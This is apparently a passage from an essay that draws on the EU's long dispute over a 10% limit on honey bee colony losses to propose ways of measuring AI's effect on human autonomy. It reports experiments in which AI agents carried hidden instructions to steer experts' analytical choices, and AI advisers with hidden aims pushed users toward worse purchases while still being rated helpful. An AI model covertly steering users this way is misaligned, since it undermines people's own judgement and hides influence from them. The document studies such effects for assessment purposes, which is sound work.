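The deadlock lasted years. In October 2018 the committee again failed to adopt the guidance. EU Reporter's *Member states 'put #Bees at risk by failure to adopt guidance'* called this surprising, since most of the same governments had supported the ban on neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides that harm bees. EFSA had used the guidance in its own review of those chemicals. In July 2019 the committee approved a portion of the guidance that the news agency Agence Europe described as very small. By then the European Commission, the EU's executive, had asked EFSA to revise the whole document.

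### Four ways to set the limit

EFSA answered in June 2020 with four approaches and left the choice to the risk managers (the Commission and the member states). All four would protect bees, but they rest on different ideas of what makes a loss acceptable.

One approach was to ask only whether the colony survives. Modellers would simulate a colony through a period of extra deaths and find the largest loss it could suffer and still live to the next year or beyond. This limit has a clear biological meaning and avoids arguments over percentages, because a colony either survives or does not. It would probably have permitted larger losses than 7%. But the approach ignores temporary effects, such as a surviving colony pollinating fewer flowers or making less honey for a season. It also needs a model of the species, which EFSA had for honey bees, might have for bumble bees and did not have for solitary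 bees.

The risk managers could instead keep a predefined limit of 7% or some other figure. This option was quick, worked for all three groups of bees, and seemed strict enough for pollination to continue as before. But EFSA acknowledged that such a limit had no sound basis in biology and would depend only on what people considered acceptable.

The most logical approach was to base the limit on pollination, the service that farmers and the public care about. Risk managers would decide how much pollination they were willing to lose, and scientists would work out the colony size needed to provide the rest. EFSA judged that the data linking colony size to pollination did not exist and that getting them would take a large new research project, so this option was not practical in 2020. Similar data would be missing for most AI endpoints today. A hospital can decide how many missed tumours it will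 accept when its AI system fails, but to turn that into a limit on lost skill it must also know how often the system fails and whether colleagues catch the errors.

The remaining approach used natural variability. Colonies differ in size even without pesticides, so a loss might count as acceptable if it stays within that variation. EFSA could calculate the variation from an existing model and could assume that pollination would also stay within its normal range, but this approach relied heavily on the model.

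A large majority of member states preferred natural variability for honey bees, and the committee confirmed the choice in July 2020. The Genetic Literacy Project's *EU environmental groups say proposed pesticide rules would ‘water down’ protection* (2020) reports that fifteen countries supported it.

### Natural variability as a basis for a limit

Ippolito and colleagues estimated the variation with BEEHAVE, a computer model that simulates how a honey bee colony's size changes with the weather, the supply of flowers and bee deaths. They set up 19 scenarios across Europe and, in each one, simulated 500 colonies for a year under identical conditions without pesticides. The colonies still ended up different sizes because chance affects which bees die and which flowers they find.

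The modellers then measured the gap between the average colony and the weakest ones. When they counted every colony, a few very weak ones made the gap wide. It narrowed as the modellers left out more of the weakest.

| Share of weakest colonies left out | Resulting limit on loss (median of scenarios) | Range across scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 20.0–31.1% |
| 5% | 12.8% | 9.9–17.9% |
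| 10% | 9.7% | 7.3–13.3% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 4.8–9.1% |
| 30% | 3.9% | 3.0–6.2% |

The model does not produce a limit until someone chooses a row. On these figures, a 10% limit leaves out roughly the weakest tenth of colonies, and a 7% limit leaves out a little under a fifth. Bee biology does not favour either limit. The approach turned a disagreement about percentages of bees into one about percentages of colonies, which is easier to discuss but still requires a judgement about values.

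The choice matters because a limit based on the full range of variation can allow almost any loss. In EFSA's preliminary simulations for 2020, the weakest colonies in the most complex landscapes fell as much as 80% below the average within the first year. Some of them died in later years, so the full range would have included the loss of the entire colony.

The limit also depends on the season. With the weakest tenth left out, the median limit would be 6.0% in summer and 12.3% in autumn. Separate limits for each season or region would fit the bees better, but Ippolito and colleagues warn that such limits would need separate assessments and make it hard to apply a field study from one area to another.

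Ippolito and colleagues compared the model with untreated hives from 33 field studies and found that real colonies usually varied more than simulated ones. This is partly because the simulated landscapes were simple and the simulations left out *Varroa*, a parasitic mite that weakens many real colonies. The researchers call the error conservative because less variation gives a stricter limit. They are right about this limit, but basing limits on variation has an odd effect. If mites and poor landscapes make colonies more variable, adding them to the model would loosen the limit and give bees that were already struggling less protection from pesticides.

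EFSA changed the term from "natural" to "background" variability after comments from member states, because the colonies live in managed hives, not in the wild. The same caution would apply to people. If hospitals teach radiology unevenly, trainees' skills will vary widely even without AI, and a limit based on that variation would tolerate a large decline. For a whole society, it would also be hard to find a reference condition that AI has not already altered.

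A deeper problem is that a fall in average colony size does more harm than ordinary variation of the same size between colonies. Some colonies are always 10% smaller than average, and this does little harm because others are larger. If a pesticide makes the average colony 10% smaller, nothing offsets the loss, and many more colonies end up close to failing. Suppose colony sizes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, and a colony is in trouble below two-thirds of the original average. About 5% of colonies would be in trouble at first. If every colony then shrank by 10% of that average, the share would rise to about 12%. In this illustration, a loss well within the normal range more than doubles the number of colonies in trouble. The same arithmetic would apply to a small drop in the average skill of doctors.

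### How many colonies a field study needs

A limit is little use to a regulator if researchers cannot test whether a pesticide exceeds it. The number of colonies a study needs depends on how much colonies vary, how small a loss it must detect and what error rate the experimenters will accept.

Take a simple illustrative case with one group of treated colonies and one untreated group, in which the standard deviation of colony size is 20% of the average. The experimenters accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (a two-sided test at 5% significance). They also want an 80% chance of detecting the loss if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The approximate number of colonies in each group is then

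n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variation ÷ loss)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For a 7% loss, 20 ÷ 7 is about 2.86, and the formula gives about 128 colonies per group. For a 10% loss it gives about 63. Because the loss is squared, a move from 7% to 10% halves the size of the study, and a limit of 5% would double it.

Ippolito and colleagues made their own estimates with different assumptions. They assumed that colonies at the same field vary by 15% and that fields vary by another 5%. They also accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm, and their totals match a test for losses only. Including variation between fields increases the number of colonies needed, while the other choices reduce it.

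| Loss to detect | Illustrative formula: colonies in each group | Ippolito and colleagues: colonies in both groups together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 6,300 | 6,210–7,552 |
| 5% | About 250 | 240–304 |
| 7% | About 128 | 120–160 |
| 10% | About 63 | 60–80 |
| 20% | About 16 | 16–28 |

Their study would therefore need about half as many colonies as the illustrative one, but in both cases the 10% limit halves the work.

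All the hives at one field share the same flowers and weather, so extra hives there add less information than extra fields. To detect a 7% loss, an experimenter could use 24 fields with five hives each, or use four fewer fields with eight hives each, which would take 40 more hives in total. One large German study of 96 hives put all its treated fields in one area and all its untreated fields in another, so it had little more than one comparison between two places, however many hives it used. A trial that gave an AI tutor to one school and withheld it from another would have the same fault, even with a thousand pupils in each.

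Real studies also tend to be less sensitive than the calculations suggest. On EFSA's assumptions, a Swedish experiment with 96 hives at 16 fields should have been able to detect a loss of about 8%, but its researchers calculated that the smallest loss it could detect was 19%. After another year on some of the same farms, they reported that the two years of data together could reveal effects below 5%. The largest experiment that Ippolito and colleagues describe had 198 hives at 33 fields in Germany, Hungary and the UK. It should have been able to detect a loss of about 7%, but colonies differed so much between countries that it could reliably detect only considerably larger losses.

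In 2010, European plant-protection experts recommended a minimum design of four hives at one treated field and four at one untreated field, which can detect a loss of about 25%. If such a study finds no significant difference, it has not shown that the pesticide is safe, because it might well have missed a 20% loss of bees, twice the limit that ministers later chose.

### Ministers choose 10%

In June 2021 a clear majority of agriculture ministers supported an EU-wide limit of 10%. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political support by Member States* (2021) quotes Stella Kyriakides, then health commissioner, who argued that 10% was significantly lower than the losses allowed under the existing rules and was "realistic, allowing for the conduct of field studies". She also wanted to end the deadlock so that the assessment of honey bees could be updated after almost 20 years.

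Campaigners compared the new number with the unused 2013 guidance instead of the rules in force, and by that standard it was less protective. As early as July 2020, Agence Europe's *PAN Europe denounces Member States’ attempt to bury protective measures for bees* reported PAN Europe's alarm at the plan to abandon the 2013 approach. In the group's own *A new guidance document to better protect bees against pesticides*, its director blamed the long delay on a "massive campaign" by the agricultural lobby. Berardi (2025) similarly argues that pesticide companies kept control of the assessment by defining what counted as "sound science". A strict limit will always look unscientific if the only acceptable evidence is a perfectly controlled field study that nobody can run.

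The committee's secrecy made these accusations hard to settle. Greens/EFA's *Protection of bees against harmful pesticides* complained that governments were deciding "in the dark", and the European Ombudsman took up a complaint about access to member states' positions.

A 10% limit that regulators enforce would protect bees better than a 7% limit that they ignore. The Commission had a point about testing, since the 60 to 80 hives needed are within the range of completed studies. But the Swedish and three-country experiments show that a study that should be large enough to detect a 10% loss may still miss it.

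### Should a limit depend on what can be detected?

Ippolito and colleagues recommend that a limit be "realistically measurable" in field studies. If nobody can tell whether a product breaks the limit, its maker can submit a weak study, find no effect and claim to have met the limit. A strict limit may then protect bees less than a looser one that can be enforced through field studies.

The objection is that how much harm a bee colony can withstand doesn't depend on how expensive experiments are. A limit based on what a study can detect also changes for reasons unrelated to harm. Under the assumptions of the illustrative formula, a hospital with 20 trainees in each group could detect only a decline of about 18% or more. A chatbot company with a million users in each group could detect a difference of less than 0.1%. It would make no sense to tolerate an 18% decline in the hospital, which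 could lead to deaths, while forbidding a 0.1% difference online, which might be trivial.

The 7% limit had the same problem, because it was based partly on what beekeepers could notice, just as the other number reflects what a statistician could detect.

It seems better to set the limit according to the harm and then use a confidence interval to judge how convincingly a study shows that the loss is smaller. If a study estimates a loss of 3% but its interval runs from no loss to 15%, it has not shown that a product meets a 10% limit. A small study would usually give a wide interval and fail to clear the product, so the company would have a reason to run a better one. *Analysis of the evidence to support the definition of Specific Protection Goals* (Auteri, Arce and colleagues, 2022) cites simulations in which such intervals controlled the risk of missing a real effect better than the method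 that EU regulators use for aquatic animals. This approach doesn't make the study cheaper. If a good enough study is impossible, the risk managers still have to decide whether to approve the product without one, but they will at least know that they are doing so.

Regulators require a field study only if cheaper laboratory tests fail to show that a pesticide poses a low risk. EFSA calibrates the laboratory pass mark to the limit on reductions in colony size, which requires inferring the effect on a colony from the deaths of individual bees. A stricter limit therefore causes more products to fail the laboratory tests and need a field study.

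### The weaker basis for wild bees

The 2013 guidance also applied the honey bee limit to bumble bees and solitary bees because nothing better was available. Auteri and colleagues looked for better evidence in 2022 and found little. Europe has 68 species of bumble bee and about 1,900 of solitary bee, but the usable field studies covered only one species of each. There were seven data sets for the bumble bee and eight for the solitary bee, most collected without agreed methods. None of the available population models was ready to use.

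The two groups also need different attributes. A bumble bee colony dies every winter, so the relevant attributes are pollination and the production of queens that can found new colonies in spring. Solitary bees have no colonies, so the relevant attribute is whether a population replaces itself. Both groups are probably more vulnerable than honey bees, because honey bee colonies are large enough to absorb losses, while a solitary female leaves only about ten offspring.

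Real experiments have been too insensitive to support a limit close to 10%. The three-country study could reliably detect a fall in the number of bumble bee workers only if it reached 50%, and a fall in the number of brood cells that solitary bees produced only if it was well over 50%. Another study could detect changes in solitary bee reproduction only if they reached roughly 75% to 100%.

Auteri and colleagues gave the risk managers two options for wild bees. Applying the 10% limit to them too would keep the assessments consistent but imply more knowledge than anyone had. Leaving the limit undefined and relying on cautious safety factors and case-by-case judgement would be more honest about the evidence but make products harder to compare. Most member states preferred to leave it undefined until better data arrived, and they decided to require field studies more often to collect those data.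 EFSA published the revised guidance in May 2023, with the 10% limit for honey bees only.

The best-defined goal therefore covers honey bees, which need it less than many wild pollinators do. Zhang notes in *Towards pollinator stewardship in all policies* that many wild pollinators are declining, while managed honey bees, which count as livestock, are not, although many colonies have health problems. Honey bees have a numerical limit because beekeepers keep them in hives and scientists have counted them for a century. AI endpoints could easily develop the same bias, with precise limits for pilots and surgeons, whose skills are already tested, and none for people who consult a chatbot about their finances or marriage.

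### Where the guidance stood in 2026

Publication did not bring the guidance into force. Before the member states can endorse it, the EU has to amend its rules on the data that companies submit and the principles by which regulators judge them. *Regulation 1107/2009* (Williams, 2026), a presentation for the Commission, reported on 12 May that new texts were before the member states and that the committee might vote in June. The Council and the European Parliament would then have three months to examine the result before adoption, so even with a June vote the guidance could not have been endorsed until the autumn at the earliest. PAN Europe's *Letters* (2026) show that the committee was due to meet on 29–30 June and 24–25 September, but a vote on the bee rules at either meeting remains unconfirmed.

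Beekeepers have lost patience with the delays. Writing on behalf of BeeLife, a federation whose members keep about a third of the EU's colonies, Simon Delso (2025) points out in *Bee Guidance Document Saga* that EU law already requires an assessment of the risk to honey bees and other bees. In May 2026 she and the director of PAN Europe wrote to the Commission that the vote, first planned for 2025, was "constantly postponed".

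Their letter describes what the delay means for one insecticide, flupyradifurone. In 2022 EFSA could not rule out that it posed serious risks to wild bees, but in July 2025 the EU extended its approval to June 2029. According to PAN Europe, the Commission acknowledged in March 2026 that regulators had lacked suitable guidance to assess the chemical's effects on wild bees properly, both when they first approved it and when they renewed the approval. The Commission wants to wait for the amended rules before applying the 2023 guidance. The campaigners reply that EFSA can use the guidance now, because it assessed three neonicotinoids using an earlier scientific opinion that had not been formally adopted, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld that.

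## Candidate endpoints for human autonomy

The assessors of honey bee losses had already chosen what to count, so the dispute was about how large a loss to tolerate. With autonomy, the disagreement includes what to measure. Philosophers have defended several accounts of what makes a person autonomous, and an assessor would measure something different under each one.

### Four accounts of autonomy

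If a farmer plants whatever an AI adviser recommends, one way to judge whether he is still autonomous is to ask what he thinks of his reliance. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, compared two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants it not to move him, while the other is glad to have it. Frankfurt argued that caring which of their desires they act on makes someone a person. Gerald Dworkin (1988), in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*, described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. On this account, an assessment would measure how well the motives people act on match the ones they endorse on reflection, and the farmer counts as autonomous if he has thought about his reliance and accepts it.

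Whatever shaped the farmer's motives may also have shaped his reflection on them. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman therefore looked at how a person came to have a desire, and whether they would have resisted the process if they had paid attention to it. An assessor can test something close to this by telling people how a system influenced them and asking whether they stand by the result.

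Diana Meyers's *Self, Society, and Personal Choice* (1989) treats autonomy as a competency, a set of skills for working out what one wants and acting on it. Doctors already test a narrow version of this when they judge whether a patient is able to refuse treatment. In 1988, Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso proposed that doctors check whether the patient can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for her and reason about it. A farmer who could no longer plan a crop rotation, or explain the one he was using, would do badly by this standard even if he were content.

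Joseph Raz (1986), in *The Morality of Freedom*, also requires an adequate range of options. He imagines a man stuck in a pit who has enough food and can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but can never decide anything important. He also imagines a woman who shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so all her decisions are about staying alive. Both make choices all day, so an assessor who only counted choices would miss that their options are inadequate. For the farmer, an assessor would check whether he could still get a loan, seed and advice if he stopped using the system.

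In *Republicanism*, Philip Pettit (1997) argues that a slave is not free even if a kind master lets him do as he likes all his life, because the master has the arbitrary power to interfere at any time without answering to anyone. The company behind the farmer's adviser might similarly be able to start favouring its own seed at any time without telling him. To find out, an assessor would examine the company's powers and the farmer's remedies, and might not need to study the farmer's mind.

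*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) draws attention to people who never use the AI system themselves. It notes that research on human oversight usually focuses on the judge, physician or recruiter who works with the system, and argues that the central question is whether the person they judge can still understand, question and reshape the decision.

| Account | Attribute | Possible measure |
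|---|---|---|
| Reflective endorsement | Match between the motives people act on and those they endorse | Whether people stand by a choice after learning what influenced it |
| Competence | Ability to understand, reason, plan and act | Performance without the AI system, or at spotting its errors |
| Adequate options | Variety and importance of the choices open to people | Whether people can get work, credit or care without using AI |
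| Freedom from arbitrary power | Whether someone can interfere at will | Whether people can see, contest and reverse decisions about them |

One technology can improve some of these attributes and damage others. A translation app gives a migrant more jobs to choose from but less reason to learn the language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. These categories cover most of the table, but the case of a company that could steer the farmer and has not done so does not clearly fit either. An assessor therefore has to say which attribute an assessment covers.

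### Disempowerment potential in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure any of this. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes the stressor being studied.

One paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment, against her own values. Or she might ask it to draft a public comment,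 then submit the draft even though it misstates her position.

This definition is closest to reflective endorsement, but it also requires accurate beliefs. Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave out most loss of skill. By their definition, someone who gets GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered unless that skill was integral to seeing the world accurately or acting on their values. They also do not count deference as harmful in itself.

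A transcript rarely shows what a user values, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about her own health, so there is potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

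AI models did the classification. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. An assistant that fails to correct a mistaken statistic has mild potential to distort reality, and one that confirms a delusion has severe potential. For actions, the scale runs from a user who asks "should I send this now?" to one who hands over many decisions in different parts of life. Anthropic published these approximate rates in its summary of the research:

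| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The risk also varies by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

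The classifier is probably good enough to rank subjects by risk, but its severe rates are less certain. When Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with human labels on a four-level scale, over 95% were within one level. That measure counts a "severe" rating as agreement even when the person chose "moderate". Small errors also matter more when severe cases are rare. If the classifier wrongly marked only 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, false positives would make up nearly two-thirds of a measured rate of 1 in 1,300. The researchers also warn against treating the figures as precise.

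The trend analysis used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps these for longer. Moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Users had begun to discuss riskier subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, although the rise was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. The users who leave ratings may also have changed, or become more willing to discuss their troubles. And as models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes become rarer, so conversations with moderate or severe potential would make up a larger share of rated conversations even if their number stayed the same.

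Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to undermine their autonomy than to conversations in general. Ratings fell below average when the transcript contained signs that a user had acted against their own values or judgement. Often the sign was that the user came back to express regret. One group of users had sent partners and relatives messages that Claude drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

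### What "potential" leaves out

Evidence of actual harm was rarer. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%. The researchers think these figures are probably too low, since users who regret following advice have no particular reason to return and tell the chatbot.

A larger problem for an assessor is that the entity in these figures is the conversation, not the person. A hundred severe conversations could come from a hundred people who had one each, or from one person who has stopped making decisions alone. The researchers examined each transcript separately, so they could not tell these cases apart or see whether the effects built up. They also could not know what a user would have believed or done without Claude. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the neighbours are spying on him may have been just as sure of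 it before the conversation.

In ecological terms, disempowerment potential is closer to a measure of exposure than of effect, which makes it useful for deciding whom to study. The next step would be to recruit consenting people who talk to chatbots about their relationships, ask them what they value, and then follow them over time. Sharma and colleagues recommend user interviews, analysis across several sessions and randomised trials.

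### Measuring deference where no answer is right

Experimenters usually detect overreliance by giving people wrong advice and counting how many accept it. This only works if the question has a right answer. Many decisions that experts are supposed to make themselves have no right answer, because they depend on priorities or on assumptions that the evidence cannot settle.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a way around this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming and data analysis, to assess an advisory service for members of a fictional farming cooperative, and then had to recommend that the cooperative either expand the service or end it.

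*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four analytical decisions the practitioner faced, each with two defensible options. The practitioner could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could assess all the member farms or only those enrolled in the service. The practitioner could also count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more. Finally, the practitioner could use a statistical method that adjusts for differences in the farms' levels of output or one that compares how their output changed over time.

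For each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour, without the practitioners knowing. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

A coin flip picks which option the agent recommends because an expert and an agent can agree without either influencing the other. Suppose 70% of practitioners prefer yield per hectare. An agent that always recommended it would see 70% agreement even if everyone ignored the advice. If a coin picks the recommendation and everyone ignores it, the expected agreement is half of 70% plus half of 30%, which is 50%. This figure is the same however popular each option is, so agreement above 50% shows the agent's influence.

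The practitioners chose the agent's side 86% of the time. A more direct way to express the effect is

influence = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

If people follow the agent 86% of the time whichever side it takes, the measure equals 86% − 14%, or 72 percentage points, which matches the trial's estimate. A score of 0 means the agent made no difference, and 100 means it determined every decision.

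Practitioners who had already taken a side switched sides 53 percentage points more often when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect.

The agent also had a random lean on the final recommendation, but this had a smaller estimated effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, its leans on the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who checked only whether the human made the final call might therefore see little sign of deference.

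The result comes from one task with 50 people, and the cooperative was fictional, so no real harvest was at stake. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That is a flaw, but an effect of 72 points is too large to blame on flexible analysis. The effect is harder to interpret, because some practitioners may have been persuaded by a good argument while others may have gone along to save effort, and Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know how many did each. An equally articulate human colleague might also have swayed people, and the 72 points would be easier to judge next to a figure for that colleague.

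### Why self-reports would have missed it

The practitioners remembered most of their decisions accurately but were much worse at explaining where those decisions came from. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

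They may have been honest. Someone who adopts an argument because it seems sound will give that argument as the reason, and may never consider that she would have found the opposite argument just as sound an hour earlier. Researchers can detect this only by comparing people whose agent leaned one way with people whose agent leaned the other, so a questionnaire given to one person cannot reveal it.

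People were poor judges of such influence before chatbots existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed the false prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the listed price had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and pointed to the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgement.

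Asking users whether an AI system was helpful does not solve the problem either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option and shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios. In those scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. The lower ratings contain some information, but a company that saw 87% approval would not suspect that its adviser was steering users toward worse options.

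Usage logs have a different weakness, because they can record who made a choice but not whether that person would have chosen otherwise if the agent had favored the other option. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and credited people with most of the planning decisions. Because of this weakness, that finding is compatible with the trial.

### Skill after the AI is gone

The competence account calls for evidence of what people can do by themselves. The best-known study is the source of the fall in tumour detection that the safety report cites. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They studied 1,443 examinations that doctors performed without AI, comparing those from the three months before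 its introduction with those from the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of its original level.

The study measured the right attribute, unaided performance, in real patients. But it compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. Its 1,443 patients also came from only four centres, the same weakness as a bee study with many hives in few fields. And a detection rate cannot show whether doctors have lost a skill or are just concentrating less, which might be quicker to fix. A stronger replication would follow the same doctors for longer, include centres that had not yet introduced the AI, and have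 all the doctors read a fixed set of recordings at intervals.

In a randomised experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that they took alone. A version that gave hints designed by teachers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the later harm. Using AI therefore does not have to harm learning, but practice scores alone would have wrongly suggested that the ordinary chatbot improved it.

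These studies differ from research on how people perform while using the aid. The Transmitter describes one such study, in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled were worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the tool. That is a reason to redesign the tool or train its users, but it does not show that these professionals had lost any ability.

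As AI improves, unaided performance may also become the wrong thing to protect in some jobs. Few people would mind if programmers forgot how to write a sorting algorithm, as long as they could still tell whether the software worked. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while they used an AI agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts were more willing to finish less of the test so that they could break the task into parts and check the agent's output. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the weaker ones may simply have delegated more. But the attribute that Ma and colleagues propose, users' ability to evaluate the work they produce, would remain relevant even if nobody did the work by hand.

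### Testing the model instead of the person

Testing AI models is much cheaper than testing people. Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues (2025) built HumanAgencyBench, a set of simulated user requests that tests whether an AI assistant behaves in ways that support human agency. It covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding the manipulation of users' values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. AI models generate the requests and score the replies.

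The assistants available at the time gave low to moderate support overall, with wide variation between them. Anthropic's models scored highest in total but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. More capable models did not consistently do better. Those models are now out of date, but anyone can rerun the test on each new release. This is an advantage over a two-year study of users, which may outlast the product.

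HumanAgencyBench, however, measures the stressor, which is the assistant's behaviour, and not the autonomy of its users. Whether an assistant that asks clarifying questions leaves its users more capable is a separate empirical question. Some of the behaviours could backfire. If an assistant keeps handing back a decision that a tired user has good reason to delegate, she may get annoyed and switch to one that doesn't. The deference trial also shows a gap between an assistant's behaviour and its effect on users, because the agent was honest and left every decision to the practitioners, yet they followed it anyway.

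### When people choose to rely on AI

The most serious objection to all these measures is that relying on someone can be an autonomous choice. Dworkin uses the example of Odysseus, who ordered his men to tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He temporarily gave up his liberty in order to do what he wanted. A statistician who lets an AI agent choose the method so that she can spend her time on other things may be in a similar position. Assessors who use an endpoint that counts her as harmed are substituting their idea of a good life for hers.

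She may also be right about the quality of the work. IT之家 reports that 6% of the analyses done with AI in the deference trial had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The people who worked without AI were probably not a randomised group, so these figures may exaggerate the benefit. Still, it would be odd to count an analyst's extra coding errors as a sign of greater autonomy.

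Delegating to AI agents can also preserve differences between people. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for AI agents that then negotiated as buyers and sellers. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and the variation was associated with who had written the instructions. This is some evidence against the fear that agents make everyone act alike. It does not show that each person got what they wanted, because poorly written instructions also affect the outcome.

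The objection is convincing where people know what they are handing over. The practitioners in the trial chose to use an agent, but they did not agree to let random assignment decide how to measure a farm's productivity. Nobody told them that the agent had a lean, and their accounts suggest that many did not notice its effect. The lean an agent ordinarily gets from its training is no more visible to its users.

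An endpoint can allow for chosen reliance if assessors ask people in advance which decisions they want to make themselves. If the statistician reserves the choice of outcome and delegates the choice of method, only the agent's influence on the choice of outcome counts against her autonomy. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, draws on interviews with 17 scientists about what they want to verify, safeguard and keep under human control. Similar interviews could supply a starting list of decisions to ask about. Assessors should collect the answers before people have used the agent for long, because someone who has delegated everything for a year may no longer recognise which decisions they could have reserved.

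The assessor also needs to know whether people understood the influence and could withdraw from it. Christman's test suggests that the experimenter can check understanding after the task by telling each practitioner about the coin, showing her the best case for the other option, and letting her revise her choice. If she keeps it, that is some evidence that she was persuaded and did not merely go along, though people also defend past choices out of pride. To withdraw, people must still be able to do the task themselves. A doctor who can no longer find tumours unaided cannot simply decide to stop relying on the AI. Assessing chosen reliance therefore requires a separate endpoint for unaided ability wherever people may have to take a task back.

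### An endpoint for expert judgement

A draft endpoint for one group of experts can now be written using the template that EFSA used for bees. This endpoint covers only the deference part of autonomy, so skill, options and arbitrary power need other endpoints.

| Part | Draft entry | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Qualified analysts who use an AI agent to advise public bodies | Partial: the trial studied similar experts on a fictional case |
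| Attribute | Influence of the agent's lean on decisions that the analysts reserved for themselves | Partial: the trial measured influence, but did not ask analysts to reserve decisions |
| Magnitude | At most 10 percentage points more than the influence of a human colleague's lean | **Unsupported** |
| Duration | No time above the limit | **Unsupported** |
| Area | Each public body separately | **Unsupported** |

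The comparison with a human colleague is included because good advice should influence people. An analyst whom no argument could move would get a perfect score of zero, but she would be a poor choice for a public inquiry. In a test, a coin flip would also decide which side the colleague argues for.

The 10-point figure is a placeholder. Justifying a number would require an estimate of how much worse public decisions become as deference rises, and no such estimate exists for these analysts. It would also help to know how stable expert judgement is without an agent. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) reports that researchers' ratings of the same idea changed over time. If analysts would often choose differently a month later anyway, an agent that changes their choices is overriding weaker convictions than the raw figure implies. But an agent used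 by many analysts would push them all in the same direction, whereas their own changes of mind would partly cancel out.

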